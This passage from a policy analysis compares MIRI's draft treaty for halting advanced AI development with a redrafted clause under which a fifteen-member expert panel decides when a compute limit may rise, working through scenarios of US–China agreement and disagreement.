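| Both governments want to resume | Halt ends | Halt ends | Limit rises in steps, or both vote to end the halt |
| Both want to continue | Halt continues | Halt continues | Halt continues |
| They disagree, and the panel finds the conditions met | Halt continues | Halt ends | Limit rises in steps |
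| They disagree, and the panel does not | Halt continues | Halt ends | Halt continues |

**Everyone agrees that it is safe.** Suppose the halt begins in 2027. In 2041, thirteen members of the panel find that the conditions hold, and both governments accept the finding. The limit rises to 10^25 operations in 2042. Developers train new models, and the panel checks whether the alignment methods work as researchers predicted. If each round takes two years and goes well, the limit reaches 10^28 in 2048. Before then, any project to build ASI would need separate approval from the panel.

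The two governments could still lift the halt without any evidence, as they could under MIRI's draft, because they could agree to amend the new clause. Any treaty they were free to rewrite would have this limit. But the clause would require them to review the evidence on a set date, and they would have to ignore a published finding if they resumed development for commercial reasons.

**Everyone agrees that it is unsafe.** The panel votes thirteen to two that the conditions don't hold, and the halt continues until 2047. The halt would also have continued under MIRI's draft, but the panel would have had to say which conditions were unmet. Governments could then fund research on those conditions. If the panel gave new reasons every five years while researchers kept answering the old ones, outsiders could see that it was changing the standard.

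The panel might set conditions that nobody could meet, either because it was too cautious or because some members wanted a permanent ban. The two governments could change the conditions only if they agreed. The risk of setting impossible conditions would be greatest in year five, when the panel knew least, so it might be better to let a large majority of the panel revise them later.

Suppose the panel finds that the conditions hold, and the United States wants to resume development but China objects. Under MIRI's draft, China's objection would keep the limit in place, but here the limit would rise anyway.

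China could still try to control the panel by telling its appointees how to vote. If four of its five appointees refused to find that the conditions held, there could be no positive finding, however the others voted. But the clause still weakens the veto, because those four scientists would have to publish reasons that their colleagues in other countries could examine, which would be more embarrassing than a silent veto. Without the requirement for votes from each side, the American appointees and the five elected members could outvote China's scientists, and China would probably never sign.

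Suppose the panel finds that ASI is still too dangerous, but a new American president wants to resume. With a simple expiry date, the president could end the halt for the whole world by refusing to renew it. Under the redrafted clause, the halt would continue. The United States could still withdraw, though it would lose its chips, or openly break the treaty. The clause would not stop a superpower willing to do that, but it would keep the halt from ending just because countries failed to agree.

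The halt also continues if the panel splits nine to six in favour of resuming, because a positive finding needs ten votes. The clause therefore still favours keeping the halt, and one or two overly cautious members could keep it in place for five years or more after it is no longer needed. People who think the danger is small could ask for a simple majority instead.

The clause would matter only if the halt lasted until the first vote in year fifteen. If the rate of collapse that Lifland estimates for the first five years continued, the chance of that would be between 22% and 28%. If the risk fell after the early years, the chance would be about 42% to 45%. A ten-year term would make the parties more likely to ever use the procedure, but would give researchers less time before the first vote.

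The two governments would probably find it easier to agree on such a rule in 2027 than in 2041. At the start, neither could be sure whether it would later want to resume or object, so both would have some reason to want a fair judge. But a government that already expected to be behind in fifteen years would prefer to keep its veto.
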